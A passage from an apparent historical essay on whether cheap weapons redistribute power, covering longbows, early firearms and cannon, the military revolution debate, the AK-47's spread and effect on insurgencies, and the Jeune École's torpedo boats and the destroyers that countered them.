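The writer Christine de Pizan expressed the same fear in 1412–13. She thought a prince could do nothing more foolish than let the common people arm themselves, and she advised a prince who had too few nobles to hire foreign soldiers, as the Italians did. She had lived through the Paris uprising of 1382, when rebels seized thousands of lead mallets that the city had stored for use against the English. In *The golden age of mercenaries*, Leeson and Piano (2021) similarly argue that political circumstances constrained the rulers of Italian city-states such as Venice and Florence when they chose between citizen soldiers and mercenaries.

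These French writers feared armed commoners in general. The 1394 limit applied to crossbowmen as well as archers, which makes little sense if the government thought crossbows were safe. The claim that the French overtook the English "en peu de temps" (in a short time) is also hard to believe, because archers took so long to train. Rogers writes that the French tried many times to raise a comparable body of archers and never succeeded.

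Contamine adds that French rulers usually wanted their towns to be well armed. The historian Laura Crombie describes archery and crossbow guilds across northern France and the Low Countries, and their competitions could fill a marketplace for weeks. In October 1465, near the end of Louis XI's war with a league of princes, the Paris city authorities armed about 22,000 men for the king, with his full agreement. Allen and Leeson stress that nobles could turn trained commoners against a king, but a king could also use them against his nobles.

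### When France and Scotland tried archers

France eventually adopted archers on a large scale. In 1445 Charles VII set up a permanent army of 1,500 small units called lances, each with two archers, according to the Musée de l'Armée's *A time of reform and experimentation*. In 1448 he added the *francs-archers*, or free archers, a militia of commoners who paid no tax in return for their service. The law that created them required them to carry a bow, a sheaf of arrows, a helmet, a sword and a dagger, according to the summary in Book and Sword's *French and Burgundian Military Ordinances*. Another text describes four kinds of free archer, only one of which used a bow, so fewer of them may have been able to shoot than the name suggests.

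*Guns and Goddams*, a study of the war in Normandy, concludes that the French had overtaken the English in both infantry and artillery by 1449–50. The chronicler Thomas Basin, quoted by Contamine, wrote that Charles VII won with only his 1,500 lances and free archers, without having to force the nobles to serve.

Charles seems to have succeeded because he had regular taxes and a permanent army, which earlier French kings had lacked. Allen and Leeson could reply that he was secure enough by then to trust his subjects with bows. That seems less likely, because several of the greatest princes in France had rebelled against him in 1440, only eight years before he created the free archers.

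Scotland fits the theory even less well. Its armies relied mainly on commoners with long spears, and a spear is as easy for a rebel to obtain as a bow. In 1424 the parliament of James I banned football and ordered men to practise archery from the age of twelve. James had good reason to fear his nobles, some of whom murdered him in 1437, yet he wanted his subjects to learn the bow. In the 1450s another parliament repeated the order and banned golf as well. Scotland still produced far fewer archers than England, so the difficulty seems to have been getting enough people to practise.

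### Tradition, sieges and hired crossbowmen

England had a large head start in archery. In the late 1380s Gaston Phoebus, a French count who wrote a famous book on hunting, told readers who wanted to learn bow hunting to go to England, where it was a way of life. Wadge argues that England's military archery grew out of this civilian habit. At Troyes in eastern France, by contrast, officials who searched houses for weapons in 1474 counted 287 crossbows and only 37 bows.

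A tradition of archery was not enough. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, May 9, 2025 (On Lighter Bows)* (2025) points out that many societies with a long history of archery used much weaker bows. English armies once made little use of archery. Kench found that Edward I's infantry in Wales in 1277 had 3,600 archers but only 16,000 arrows, fewer than five each. The king's 106 mounted crossbowmen had 170,000 bolts. Archers became important during the wars in Wales and Scotland over the next sixty years, and the six-foot bow appeared around 1300–1320. Rogers also credits these wars with giving England its pool of strong archers. Even with the right laws, the French would have needed several decades to catch up.

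In *The Archer's Tale*, Taliaferro (2015) puts more weight on English society, which he thinks gave common people unusual chances to rise, partly because of the Black Death. But the plague reached England in 1348, two years after Crécy, so it may help explain why archers later prospered but not why England adopted the longbow.

Crossbows were also useful for defending walls and ships, because a crossbowman could keep his weapon drawn while he waited behind cover. The English bought crossbows for this purpose. In the early years of the war the Tower issued 687 of them, mostly to the fleet, and it went on supplying them to castles for decades. Still, it often sent more longbows than crossbows, as in 1383, when Roxburgh Castle received 100 longbows and 12 crossbows. The needs of a siege may explain why France kept its crossbows, but not why it failed to add longbows.

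France could also hire experts. Kench estimates that there were 4,000–6,000 Genoese crossbowmen at Crécy. A rich king who could hire thousands of trained men had less reason to spend twenty years training his own. Allen and Leeson's theory also predicts that a king who feared rebellion would hire foreigners, so hiring the Genoese is consistent with both explanations.

### How stable was England?

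England's history fits poorly with Allen and Leeson's claim that it was the only kingdom stable enough to risk the longbow. The six-foot bow came into use under Edward II. His barons killed his favourite in 1312 and fought him in 1321–22, and his wife and her allies deposed him in 1327. Another rebellion removed Richard II in 1399. France had terrible civil wars in this period, but its nobles did not depose a king. Henry IV, who took Richard's throne, faced years of revolts, but in 1410 he still accepted a petition that all servants and labourers should own bows and practise on Sundays and feast days.

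During the Wars of the Roses, rival nobles raised archers from their own lands and fought over the throne for thirty years, the kind of conflict a ruler should fear under the theory. Edward IV won the crown by force in 1461, lost it in 1470 and won it back in 1471. He still took an army to France in 1475 that was nearly nine-tenths archers, and he approved a new archery law in 1477. If kings had chosen weapons mainly to prevent rebellion, they should have discouraged archery.

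Perhaps it was too late by then to give up the longbow. A king who stopped training archers would have weakened his own army at once, while his rivals could still recruit men who already knew how to shoot. This would explain why England kept the longbow, but not its rise under Edward II.

Fear of armed commoners was real in France and may have spoiled the 1394 effort. But the evidence better fits the simpler explanation that, while longbows were cheap, good archers took decades to produce, and England had started earlier.

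### Whose power rose

The English Crown gained the most. France was much richer and had far more knights, but for about a century archers helped England fight it on equal terms or better. Victories also brought in ransoms. The English captured King Jean II of France at Poitiers and in 1360 set his ransom at £500,000, about twenty years of the Crown's ordinary income. Henry of Grosmont, an English earl, apparently made more than £80,000 from prisoners taken at Auberoche and Bergerac, enough to pay 1,000 archers for nearly nine years. But by the end of 1453 the English had lost all their French lands except Calais.

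Yeomen, the small landholders who supplied many of the archers, gained some power relative to knights. Knights had once been fairly safe in battle because their enemies wanted to ransom them. Rogers cites a war in Flanders in 1127 in which about a thousand knights fought for over a year and the enemy killed only one. He says more than 1,600 French knights died at Agincourt. Archers also earned 6d a day, three times what a labourer had earned under Edward I. Taliaferro argues that success in war helped archers rise in society, though the labour shortage after the Black Death raised wages for other workers too.

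Nobles and knights still ran the army. In 1468 Lord Mountjoy contracted to bring 60 men-at-arms and 2,940 archers to Brittany. The archers did most of the fighting in such a force, but Mountjoy recruited them and the king paid him for their service.

Rogers thinks archers also helped common people gain influence in Parliament. The first record of the Commons meeting separately from the Lords dates from 1341, soon after the archers' early victories, and in 1351 Parliament won control of the taxes on wool. Rogers notes that a man needed an income of 40 shillings a year from land to vote, and that the same income obliged him to own a bow.

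Rogers cautions that the connection was not simple, and the voting rule is poor evidence for it. Under Edward I, men with less than 40 shillings were also expected to own bows, according to Kench's list of military duties, and Parliament introduced the rule in 1429–30 to stop poorer men from voting. Most members of the Commons were gentry, who could bargain with the king because he needed their consent to taxes. Archers may have helped them indirectly, since the king needed taxes partly to pay archers' wages.

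The revolt of 1381, which a new poll tax set off across much of England, is a test of whether longbows gave commoners much power over their lords. Rogers writes that most of the rebels carried longbows and that their leader, Wat Tyler, had served in France. They entered London and killed the chancellor and the treasurer. But Richard II's companions killed Tyler at a meeting, and the king took back his promise to end serfdom. The rebels did get rid of the poll tax.

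An army needed arrows as well as bows. Thieves took 819 bows from the Tower that summer but only 376 arrows, less than one for every two bows. A royal army would have had nearly 40,000 arrows for that many archers. The government also easily replaced what it had lost, and early in 1382 the counties sent it about 3,000 new bows. Richard II does not seem to have concluded from the revolt that archery was dangerous, since seven years later he agreed to a law that encouraged servants and labourers to practise it.

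## Firearms, from royal cannon to the AK-47

Gunpowder did away with the years of training that archery required, because it supplied the force that had come from the archer's muscles. A recruit could learn to load and fire a handgun in a few weeks. Gunpowder therefore armed villagers, but it also helped kings batter down their nobles' castles, because only a rich ruler could afford cannon in large numbers.

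### Handguns and armour

An *arquebus* was a handgun light enough to fire from the shoulder. A *musket* was heavier, and at first a soldier had to rest the barrel on a forked stand. According to Fletcher (2022), in *Agents of Firearms Supply in Sixteenth-century Italy*, firearms decided a battle in the Italian Wars for the first time in 1503. Florence hired Spanish and German instructors for its militia and made the men drill with firearms from 1508. Local men learned quickly, and by 1557 about a third of the Duke of Ferrara's infantry carried arquebuses.

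The pope's military accounts for 1551–52 record 225 gold ducats for 200 arquebuses, or about 1.1 ducats each. They also record 260 ducats as a month's wages for 30 horsemen with arquebuses, or about 8.7 ducats each. An arquebus therefore cost about four days of a horseman's pay, while a plain longbow had cost an English archer about three days' pay.

Shooting cost roughly the same too. Bow vs Musket's *Prices of Weapons in Early 16th C Holland* (2021) gives 0.5 stuivers a shot for a heavy gun with the best powder, and 0.05 for a light gun with coarse powder and recycled lead. An arrow cost 0.14 stuivers and a crossbow bolt 0.42, though an archer could sometimes reuse his arrows. The handgun's unit cost was ordinary, but it was much cheaper to adopt because it took so little training.

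It also hit far harder. *Material Culture and Military History*, by Krenn, Kalaus and Hall, describes how the provincial armoury in Graz, Austria, tested 14 of its old guns in 1988–89. The team clamped each gun in a frame, fired it electrically and tracked the balls with instruments, taking 325 shots in all. An arquebus ball left the barrel with about 1,750 J of energy, and a musket ball with about 3,100 J, which is some 25 times the energy of an arrow from a very strong longbow.

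But round balls slow down quickly. Those fired from the Graz guns left the muzzle at an average of 454 metres per second and lost about 2.5 metres per second for every metre they flew. At that rate, a ball would lose a quarter of its energy in 24 metres and nearly half in 50. Krenn and colleagues write that the balls lost most of their energy within 30–50 metres, which is a little stronger than their figures support.

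The guns were also inaccurate. A ball picks up spin in a smooth barrel and curves in flight, like a sliced tennis ball. At 100 metres, six of the ten long guns scattered their shots so widely that they could hit a man-sized target only by luck. Soldiers were more likely to hit a crowd. In eighteenth-century trials, about 60% of shots hit a target 30 metres wide from 75 metres away, and 20% hit it from 300 metres.

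Armour still gave some protection against firearms. The Graz team fired a pistol ball with 907 J of energy from 8.5 metres at a piece of sixteenth-century horse armour nearly 3 mm thick. The ball went through the plate but stopped in the linen behind it, and the team thought a wearer would only have been bruised. Meanwhile, the thickest breastplates that armourers sold grew from about 2 mm in the fifteenth century to about 6 mm by the late sixteenth, and a suit that had seldom weighed more than 15 kg now weighed 25 kg.

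As a rough estimate from the 1.6 rule for tearing sheet metal, doubling the thickness of the Graz plate would raise the energy needed to pierce it from about 900 J to about 2,800 J. A musket ball would have about 2,200 J left after 30 metres, so a rich man could still protect his chest from most musket fire, though not his arms and legs.

Hall, who interpreted the Graz results, thinks the pistol did more than the musket to end the dominance of the armoured lancer. Both pistols in the tests hit their target at least 85% of the time at 30 metres, and a horseman could ride close before he fired. But a pistol needed a *wheellock*, a mechanism that made its own sparks. Wheellocks were expensive and unreliable, so most foot soldiers kept a simpler lock that used a burning cord. If Hall is right, the armoured lancer lost his dominance largely to other horsemen with expensive guns.

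### Guns outside the army

Handguns soon spread beyond the armies that first used them. Fletcher (2026), in *The Firearm Revolution*, argues that militia service put guns into ordinary homes. Farmers used them, and bandits' use of them led other people to demand guns for self-defence. Italian states banned wheellocks, which a man could hide under his clothes, but exempted elite bodyguards and some people of high rank. Bandits and travellers carried wheellocks despite the bans.

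Governments found it hard to stop this because they needed a healthy gun industry. In 1562 the valley of Valtrompia, in Venetian territory, made about 25,000 guns for export. Ten years later, during a war with the Ottomans, it was making 300 a day. Venice had to permit exports in peacetime to keep the craftsmen it needed in war. It licensed each shipment, but in 1531 it ordered the arrest of two former constables of Brescia's city gates for letting smugglers take out guns and wheat.

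The gunmakers used their position to win tax privileges and exemption from militia drill. In 1553 a Venetian official called the locals untameable Lutherans and complained that everyone in the area had an arquebus and "even the women carry two". The locals had gained some power over Venice, though perhaps more because it needed their workshops than because it feared their guns.

### Why cannon favoured rich rulers

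The first cannon were cheap. Rogers cites one that cost 13s 4d in 1353, the price of ten plain longbows. A springald, a large siege engine that shot bolts, cost five times as much as that cannon at the time. But early cannon could not break a town's walls, so besiegers used them to smash houses and still had to starve the defenders out.

Between about 1400 and 1430, gunsmiths made the barrels of large cannon two or three times as long in proportion to the ball, so the expanding gas pushed the ball for longer. Powder-makers began mixing their ingredients wet and drying the mixture into grains, which burned faster. Some gunners thought the new powder was three times as strong as the old. These changes made sieges much shorter. Harfleur, a port in Normandy, held out against the English for more than three months in 1440, but surrendered to the French in 1449 after 17 days of bombardment.

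Cannon became about a third cheaper for their weight in the same period, yet they helped the rich more than ever because an army needed so many of them. In 1409 Christine de Pizan thought it took 248 guns to capture a stronghold. By 1442 the French government was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on bows, arrows, lances and other traditional equipment.

Rogers describes a cycle in which a king with cannon could take the castles of nobles and neighbours who defied him. He then taxed more land, bought more cannon and paid a larger army, which let him take still more castles. Rogers cites an estimate that central governments in western Europe doubled their tax revenue per head, after inflation, between 1450 and 1500.

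In the 1520s, about a century after cannon began to break walls, Italian engineers countered them with low, thick ramparts backed with earth, which absorbed cannonballs. They added *bastions*, gun platforms that stuck out from the wall so that defenders could fire along the ditch at anyone attacking the wall on either side.

These fortresses worked, but they were very expensive. Elizabeth I spent over £50,000 on the walls of Berwick, an English town on the Scottish border, between 1558 and 1561, according to Northumberland Archives, and Newcastle University puts the total at over £120,000. An Elizabethan foot soldier earned about 8d a day, so £120,000 would have paid nearly 10,000 soldiers for a year. Even so, work stopped in 1569, before the builders had started on the upper ramparts, according to English Heritage's *Berwick-upon-Tweed Castle and Ramparts*.

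Such walls could ruin a city that paid for them without help. Antwerp, one of the richest cities in Europe, spent millions of guilders on new fortifications between 1542 and 1562. Its citizens were still paying taxes for them more than a century later, according to Limberger's *City government and public services in Antwerp, 1500-1800*. The republic of Siena began building walls in 1553. It spent so much on them that it could not hire enough soldiers to defend them, and it fell to Florence and its allies in 1555.

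### The military revolution debate

In a 1955 lecture, the historian Michael Roberts argued that these changes amounted to a "military revolution" in Europe between 1560 and 1660. Commanders replaced the lance and pike with lines of drilled musketeers. Their armies grew, in some states tenfold, and governments had to raise more taxes and hire more officials to support them.

Geoffrey Parker extended the argument in a 1988 book. He put more weight on warships with heavy guns and on the new fortresses, which made sieges longer and so required larger armies. He also thought the military revolution helped explain how Europeans came to control more than a third of the world's land by 1775.

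Rogers objected that a change lasting several centuries is hardly a revolution. He proposed a series of shorter ones, each partly a response to an imbalance the last had created. In the fourteenth century, foot soldiers with bows and pikes overcame cavalry. Cannon defeated castles in the fifteenth, but the new fortresses of the sixteenth withstood cannon. The drilled armies that Roberts described followed. Parker has since adopted this model in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?* (2022).

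Rogers's version fits the question of cheap weapons better because power did not always move in the same direction. Foot soldiers helped poorer states against richer ones, cannon helped large kingdoms absorb small neighbours, and fortresses restored some protection to defenders who could afford them.

A serious objection is that small states were still common in Europe long after 1648, as the political scientist Scott Abramson pointed out in 2017. Cannon had been breaking walls for two centuries by 1648. If only large states could afford to defend themselves, most of the small ones should have disappeared much earlier.

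In *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation*, Mangini and Petroff (2022) reply that a city rich enough to buy its own fortifications could stay independent. Most cities could not afford them, and alliances between cities often failed because each member hoped the others would pay. A king could tax every city and spend the money on defending the border.

They tested this on more than 6,000 European towns and cities. Before gunpowder mattered in sieges, places near limestone, a basic building material, were more likely to build walls. Afterwards, being near limestone made no such difference, and artillery-proof walls tended to stand near borders. This suggests that rulers chose the sites for strategic reasons and helped pay for the walls.

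The pattern is good evidence that states organised the new defences, but it cannot prove that gunpowder created those states. *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650* raises the possibility that strong administrations came first and enabled the new warfare. France partly supports this, since Charles VII already had his taxes and permanent army when he retook Normandy with cannon. Cannon probably helped rulers most when they were already good at collecting money.

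### The musket and two revolutions

Orwell credited the musket with the success of the American and French revolutions, and the American case supports him at first. In April 1775 colonists with muskets attacked a British column returning from Concord, Massachusetts. By the end of the day, about 270 British soldiers were killed, wounded or missing. For the rest of the war, local militias made it very hard for the British to hold the countryside once their army had moved on.

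The Americans had far more trouble with gunpowder. In August 1775 George Washington learned that his army outside Boston had enough for only about nine shots a man. Gunpowder is mostly saltpetre, and the colonies produced very little of it. The historian Orlando Stephenson calculated in 1925 that about 90% of the powder available to the Americans in the first two and a half years of the war came from abroad, either ready-made or as saltpetre.

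France was the most important supplier. From 1776 it secretly sent the Americans muskets, cannon and powder through a front company run by the playwright Beaumarchais. Some of these arms arrived before the American victory at Saratoga in October 1777, which persuaded France to enter the war openly. At Yorktown in 1781, nearly 8,000 French soldiers fought beside Washington's army while a French fleet kept the British navy from rescuing the trapped garrison, whose surrender effectively decided the war.

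Washington had little faith in armed civilians. He told Congress in 1776 that depending on militia was "resting upon a broken staff", and he asked for a permanent army with longer enlistments. After independence, farmers in Massachusetts rebelled over debts and taxes. In January 1787 they marched on the government arsenal at Springfield, many carrying muskets. The militia guarding it fired cannon, killing four of the rebels, and the rest fled.

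On 14 July 1789, a crowd in Paris took about 30,000 government muskets from the Invalides, a military hospital, and then went to the Bastille fortress to find powder. The fortress surrendered after soldiers who had changed sides arrived with cannon. By then the king's commanders doubted that the rest of their troops would fire on the people, and this doubt probably helped the revolution more than the muskets did.

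The new rulers of France soon faced armed crowds themselves. In October 1795 thousands of Parisians, many of them National Guardsmen with muskets, marched against the government. It had about 5,000 soldiers and a young general, Napoleon Bonaparte, who had sent for forty cannon. The cannon broke up the attack. The republic had already crushed a large peasant rising in the rural Vendée with an army raised partly by conscription.

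Orwell gives the musket too much credit for the American and French revolutions. Muskets made both easier to start and harder to suppress, but the Americans also needed a foreign government's help and a regular army to win, and the French needed the king's soldiers to desert him.

### Adwa and Omdurman

Orwell included the Abyssinians, or Ethiopians, among the peoples who had used cheap rifles to fight for their independence. They won their best-known victory at Adwa on 1 March 1896, against an invading Italian army. Two and a half years later, a British-led army destroyed a Sudanese one at Omdurman, near Khartoum. Both African armies were large and had breech-loading rifles, so the two battles make a useful comparison. The numbers are approximate, especially for the African armies.

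| | Adwa, 1896 | Omdurman, 1898 |
|---|---|---|
| European-led army | 17,700 men, 56 cannon | 25,800 men, 44 cannon, 20 machine guns, and gunboats on the Nile |
| African army | 100,000 men, at least 70,000 with rifles, about 40 cannon | 52,000 men, perhaps 15,000 with rifles |
| European-led army's dead | 6,000 | 48 |
| African army's dead | 4,000–7,000 | 10,800 |

Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia had spent years buying rifles from French, Russian and other suppliers. The poet Arthur Rimbaud, by then a trader, sold him about 2,000 old ones in 1887. Italy, which hoped to make Ethiopia a protectorate, also sent him rifles and lent him money. By 1896 many of his men had rifles about as good as those of the Italian infantry, who carried an older model.

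Menelik also had a government that could put those rifles to use. He taxed his provinces, persuaded rival nobles to join him and brought a huge army hundreds of kilometres north. Both armies at Adwa were running short of food, and the Italian government was pressing its general, Oreste Baratieri, for a victory. He advanced at night with poor maps, his brigades lost touch with one another, and the Ethiopians overwhelmed them separately. The rifles do not fully explain the Ethiopian victory, because Baratieri might have avoided the disaster with better maps or more patience.

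The Sudanese were followers of the Mahdi, a religious leader who had driven out the country's Egyptian rulers in the 1880s. They had captured many of their rifles from Egyptian forces, but they had no reliable foreign supplier, and much of their ammunition was homemade and poor. At Omdurman their ruler, the Khalifa, sent them across an open plain in daylight. Artillery, machine guns and massed rifle fire stopped most of them hundreds of metres from the British line. Nearly half of the 48 dead on the British side fell in a single unnecessary cavalry charge.

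The British commander, Herbert Kitchener, had prepared for more than two years. His engineers laid about 370 km of railway across the desert to avoid a long bend in the Nile, and trains carried food, ammunition and dismantled gunboats. Winston Churchill, who fought in the battle, wrote in *The River War* (1899) that the campaign cost about £2.35 million, half of it for railways. The machine guns were a small expense by comparison. Much of the cost of using them well came from transporting them, and an army to protect them, to Khartoum.

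Adwa kept Ethiopia independent for forty years. Italy came back in 1935 with aircraft, tanks and poison gas, and took the capital the next year. Menelik had also used his rifles against weaker peoples to the south, and in 1897 his army conquered the kingdom of Kaffa. The weapons he bought reduced Italy's military advantage over Ethiopia, but they also increased the advantage Ethiopia's rulers had over the peoples they were conquering.

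### How the AK-47 spread

The Soviet army adopted Mikhail Kalashnikov's AK-47 in 1949. It is an assault rifle, so a soldier can fire single shots or hold down the trigger to keep firing. It works when dirty, and a beginner can learn the basics in a day or so. It is closer than the longbow was to the cheap, simple weapon Orwell had in mind.

Governments were mainly responsible for spreading the AK-47. The Soviet Union shared the design with its allies, including China, and their state factories made tens of millions of the rifles. They supplied friendly governments and rebel movements. Other rifles came from badly guarded stores. When Albania's government collapsed in 1997, crowds looted more than half a million weapons from its depots, and many of them reached the Kosovo Liberation Army across the border, which was fighting Serbian rule.

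The economist Phillip Killicoat collected rifle prices from around the world in *Weaponomics* (2007). He estimated that about 100 million Kalashnikov-type rifles existed, and that one cost $534 on average in 2005. At that price, a group could arm 1,000 fighters for about half a million dollars. The rifles were roughly $200 cheaper in Africa than elsewhere, which Killicoat attributed to borders that smugglers could easily cross.

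Killicoat also found that countries with cheaper rifles had a higher risk of civil war. The rifles may not be the cause, since a government too weak to control its borders is likely to have both cheap guns and rebels. War affects prices as well. In the *Small Arms Survey 2013*, Nicolas Florquin showed that arms prices in Lebanon rose and fell with the number of deaths in neighbouring Syria. Rifles could therefore be most expensive when a new rebel group needed them.

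Ammunition is a further cost. An AK-47 on automatic fire empties a 30-round magazine in about three seconds. If 1,000 fighters each use five magazines, they need 150,000 cartridges, which weigh about two and a half tonnes. Somebody has to buy these cartridges and move them past the enemy, and has to do so again after each battle.

Audrey Kurth Cronin makes the AK-47 one of her main examples in *Power to the People* (2020), a history of how new technologies reach terrorists and insurgents. She distinguishes *closed* innovation, in which governments control who gets a technology, from *open* innovation, in which private people can buy it, adapt it and combine it with other technologies. The AK-47 began as a closed military project but became available to almost anyone. Cronin argues that violent groups usually prefer a weapon that is cheap, portable, easy to use and good enough over the most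 advanced one. The AK-47 gave them firepower close to that of an ordinary soldier.

Governments kept using the AK-47 too. Soviet troops carried it into Budapest in 1956 to put down a popular uprising. The rebels captured some of the rifles, but they had nothing comparable to the Soviet tanks.

### How much do rifles help insurgents?

Insurgents have done better in the last hundred years than before. *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), by Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, compares 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Governments won about four in five in the nineteenth century, but fewer than half after the First World War. The decline in government victories began some thirty years before the AK-47 existed, so the rifle cannot have started it.

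Lyall and Wilson blame the governments' own vehicles. A nineteenth-century army lived off the land and had to deal with local people every day, so it learned who the rebels were. A mechanised army brings its own supplies and spends less time among the population, so it finds it harder to tell rebels from bystanders and may create more rebels by punishing the wrong people. Cheap rifles could still have made matters worse for governments, but the weakness Lyall and Wilson identify was in the government armies and had little to do with the rebels' weapons.

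Outside help seems to matter more than rifles. Ben Connable and Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied 89 insurgencies for *How Insurgencies End* (2010). Among those with a clear winner, groups with a state sponsor won about twice as often as they lost, while groups whose sponsorship ended won about once for every four defeats. Insurgents also did better if they had a safe place to rest and train, and if they had a clear chain of command.

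Some of this may arise because governments are more likely to back rebels who already look strong, and to drop them when they start to lose. But the histories of particular wars also suggest that outside support matters. The Kosovo Liberation Army had plenty of cheap rifles by 1998, yet Serbian forces were driving it back the next spring. They left Kosovo only after NATO had bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days. In South Vietnam, guerrillas with AK-47s wore down the government for years with supplies from the North, but the North's regular army captured Saigon in 1975, using tanks and artillery.

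In the 1980s the CIA bought Chinese and Egyptian copies of the AK-47 for Afghan rebels fighting the Soviet army, and Pakistan gave them bases across the border. The Taliban later used the same border to recover from their defeat in 2001. When they took Kabul in August 2021, the government they overthrew still had more than 300,000 small arms that the United States had paid for. But many of its soldiers had stopped fighting as American support ended and their commanders made deals with the Taliban.

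## Torpedo boats against battleships

Only a rich state could build many battleships, so poor navies found it harder to catch up than poor armies did. From the 1870s the self-propelled torpedo seemed to offer them a way. A boat with about a dozen men could carry one, and one torpedo could sink the largest warship afloat. A group of French officers thought large numbers of these boats would end Britain's command of the sea. But Britain bought torpedoes too, and built ships armed with them to hunt the torpedo boats.

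### How the torpedo worked

Before 1866, torpedoes were mines, or explosive charges on long poles that a crew had to push against the enemy's hull. That year Robert Whitehead, a British engineer who managed a factory at Fiume in Austria-Hungary, built one that travelled by itself. Compressed air from a steel tank drove a small engine, which turned a propeller. A valve sensed the water pressure, which rises with depth, and tilted the fins to bring the torpedo back to its set depth. With the valve alone, the torpedo kept overshooting that depth, so Whitehead added a pendulum that sensed the tilt of the nose and levelled the torpedo off in time.

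The charge in a torpedo's nose exploded on contact, well below the surface. British battleships of the late 1880s had up to half a metre of armour at the waterline, but the armour ended a short way below it, and a torpedo could strike the thin hull underneath.

*French Torpedo Development before 1914* (Madsen, 2021) puts the range of early torpedoes at only about 400 metres in good conditions. At 18 knots, a torpedo would take 43 seconds to go that far. A battleship steaming at 12 knots would move 265 metres in that time, about two and a half times its own length, so the torpedo boat's crew had to estimate the battleship's course and speed accurately. Later torpedoes held air at higher pressure and had a gyroscope to keep them straight. France's 1904 model could run 600 metres at 36 knots or 2,000 metres at 24.

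### The Jeune École

The French had been trying to overtake the Royal Navy with new technology since the 1840s. They were early with steam battleships and built the first ocean-going ironclad, but each time Britain copied the idea and built more. *From a Prestige Fleet to the Jeune Ecole* (Canuel, 2018) describes how some officers concluded that France should stop competing in battleships.

In 1869 Captain Richild Grivel proposed that France avoid the Royal Navy's 20,000 guns and attack Britain's 50,000 merchant ships. He expected insurance rates to climb until, after two or three years, nobody would trust goods to a British ship. Théophile Aube, who later became an admiral, argued that once all navies had equally good ships, everyone would know which fleet would win, and the weaker side would keep its battleships in port. French cruisers would then hunt merchant ships while torpedo boats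 defended the coast and attacked when they could. The journalist Gabriel Charmes, a friend of Aube's, thought torpedo boats could also go out alone to attack warships and merchant ships.

Their followers became known as the Jeune École, or Young School. Many were junior officers who resented their admirals, and they found allies among left-wing politicians. According to Madsen, the public saw the torpedo as a democratic weapon against British tyranny and also against the aristocrats in France's own navy. Sixty years later, Orwell called battleships inherently tyrannical.

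Aube became navy minister in January 1886 and immediately stopped work on four battleships. He asked for 100 ordinary torpedo boats, 50 small gunboats and 16 cruisers, among other vessels. He also wanted 20 larger torpedo boats to fight the enemy's torpedo boats, so he clearly expected other navies to copy him.

### What a swarm cost

In July 1885 the First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that Britain's 40 new torpedo boats cost "about £10,000 or £12,000 each, without fittings", according to Hansard, the official record of debates. The battleship *Trafalgar*, which Britain began a few months later, cost about £860,000. For the price of one battleship, a navy could buy 70 to 90 of these boats. Each torpedo cost about another £400, according to *The 2nd Class Torpedo Boats Lonsdale & Nepean*, an account of two boats built for the Australian colony of Victoria.

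The boats were less economical to crew than to buy. *The new torpedo boats*, an August 1885 article in the journal *Engineering*, describes the first of the British boats as 125 feet long, with berths for 12 or 13 men and room for officers. If each boat had 15 men, 78 boats would need nearly 1,200, about twice the crew of the *Trafalgar*. Many of these men also had to be specialists. In 1885 the Royal Navy had about 1,000 seamen under instruction in torpedoes, electrical work and mining, according to Hansard's *Departmental Statement* on the navy.

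France had trouble providing this support. Madsen writes that inspectors found glaring faults in the coastal flotillas' equipment and training, and that older torpedoes were dangerous to handle. Skilled craftsmen made torpedoes almost by hand, and arsenals had to maintain them.

The boats also performed poorly at sea. After a British squadron cruised off Ireland, *Torpedo boats*, a July 1885 article in The Engineer, reported that the smaller ones were suitable only for smooth water, such as harbours and bays. According to an essay published by the U.S. Naval Institute, eight torpedo boats sailed with the fleet in that year's British manoeuvres, and each had to get its coal, water and food from an ironclad.

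In 1886 Aube tested his ideas by sending torpedo boats on a rough winter voyage from the Atlantic ports to Toulon, then setting them against battleships in summer exercises. The boats sometimes got close enough to fire, which encouraged his supporters. But, as Canuel points out, the organisers had arranged for the two sides to meet, so nobody learned whether the boats' crews, who could see only a short distance, would have found the battleships by themselves. The exercises didn't fully test countermeasures either.

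### How the large navies responded

Steel nets were among the earliest defences. The crew hung them from poles along the ship's side, so a torpedo would stop or explode before it reached the hull. They worked best when the ship was at anchor, because a ship trailing nets could move only slowly. Torpedo-makers responded by fitting net cutters to the torpedo's nose.

Electric searchlights, which large warships began to carry in the later 1870s, made it harder for torpedo boats to approach in the dark. They were most useful with *quick-firing guns*, light guns whose crews could load a shell and its powder in one piece. By the mid-1880s, a crew could fire about 12 aimed shots a minute.

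The short range of early torpedoes gave these guns time to fire. Suppose a boat approached at 20 knots, or about 10 metres a second. If lookouts spotted it 2,000 metres away by day, it needed 155 seconds to come within 400 metres, and each gun could fire about 31 shots at it. If a searchlight picked it up at 1,000 metres, each gun still had time for about 12. Torpedo boats had no armour, so one or two hits could stop them. But by 1904 a torpedo could run 2,000 metres, and a boat might not need to come any closer. Battleships then needed heavier guns to stop boats further out.

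Designers also tried to limit the damage from a hit. According to Hansard, a minister told Parliament in March 1886 that the *Trafalgar* and its sister ship, the *Nile*, would have many internal compartments and strong bulkheads as well as nets. The compartments and bulkheads would let a single hole flood only part of the ship. During the First World War, builders added bulges to the outside of hulls so that torpedoes would explode further from the ship's vital parts.

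The most effective countermeasure was a larger boat, the *torpedo-boat destroyer*. Britain's first attempt at a countermeasure, the torpedo gunboat or "catcher" of 1886, could make only 19 knots and was no faster than many of the boats it was supposed to catch. In 1893 the shipbuilder Yarrow finished HMS *Havock*, one of the first destroyers, which could make nearly 27 knots and carried four quick-firing guns and three torpedo tubes. A destroyer could therefore drive off enemy torpedo boats and then attack enemy battleships. It also coped better with rough seas than a torpedo boat did, and navies gradually stopped building small torpedo boats for work with the fleet.

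Destroyers soon stopped being cheap. The table compares the *Havock* with its predecessors and with a later destroyer of the same name. The prices are only roughly comparable, because they leave out different items of equipment.

| Vessel | Displacement | Top speed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| British torpedo boat, 1885 | 60 tons | 19 knots | £10,000–12,000 |
| Torpedo gunboat, 1886 | 450 tons | 19 knots | £33,000 |
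| HMS *Havock*, 1893 | 240 tons | 27 knots | £36,500 |
| HMS *Havock*, 1937 | 1,350 tons | 36 knots | About £250,000 |

Prices in Britain less than doubled between the two *Havocks*, so most of the increase in cost was real rather than inflation. Each navy wanted its destroyers to beat the other side's, which meant more guns, more speed and larger hulls. Makers of drones that hunt other drones may face the same pressure.

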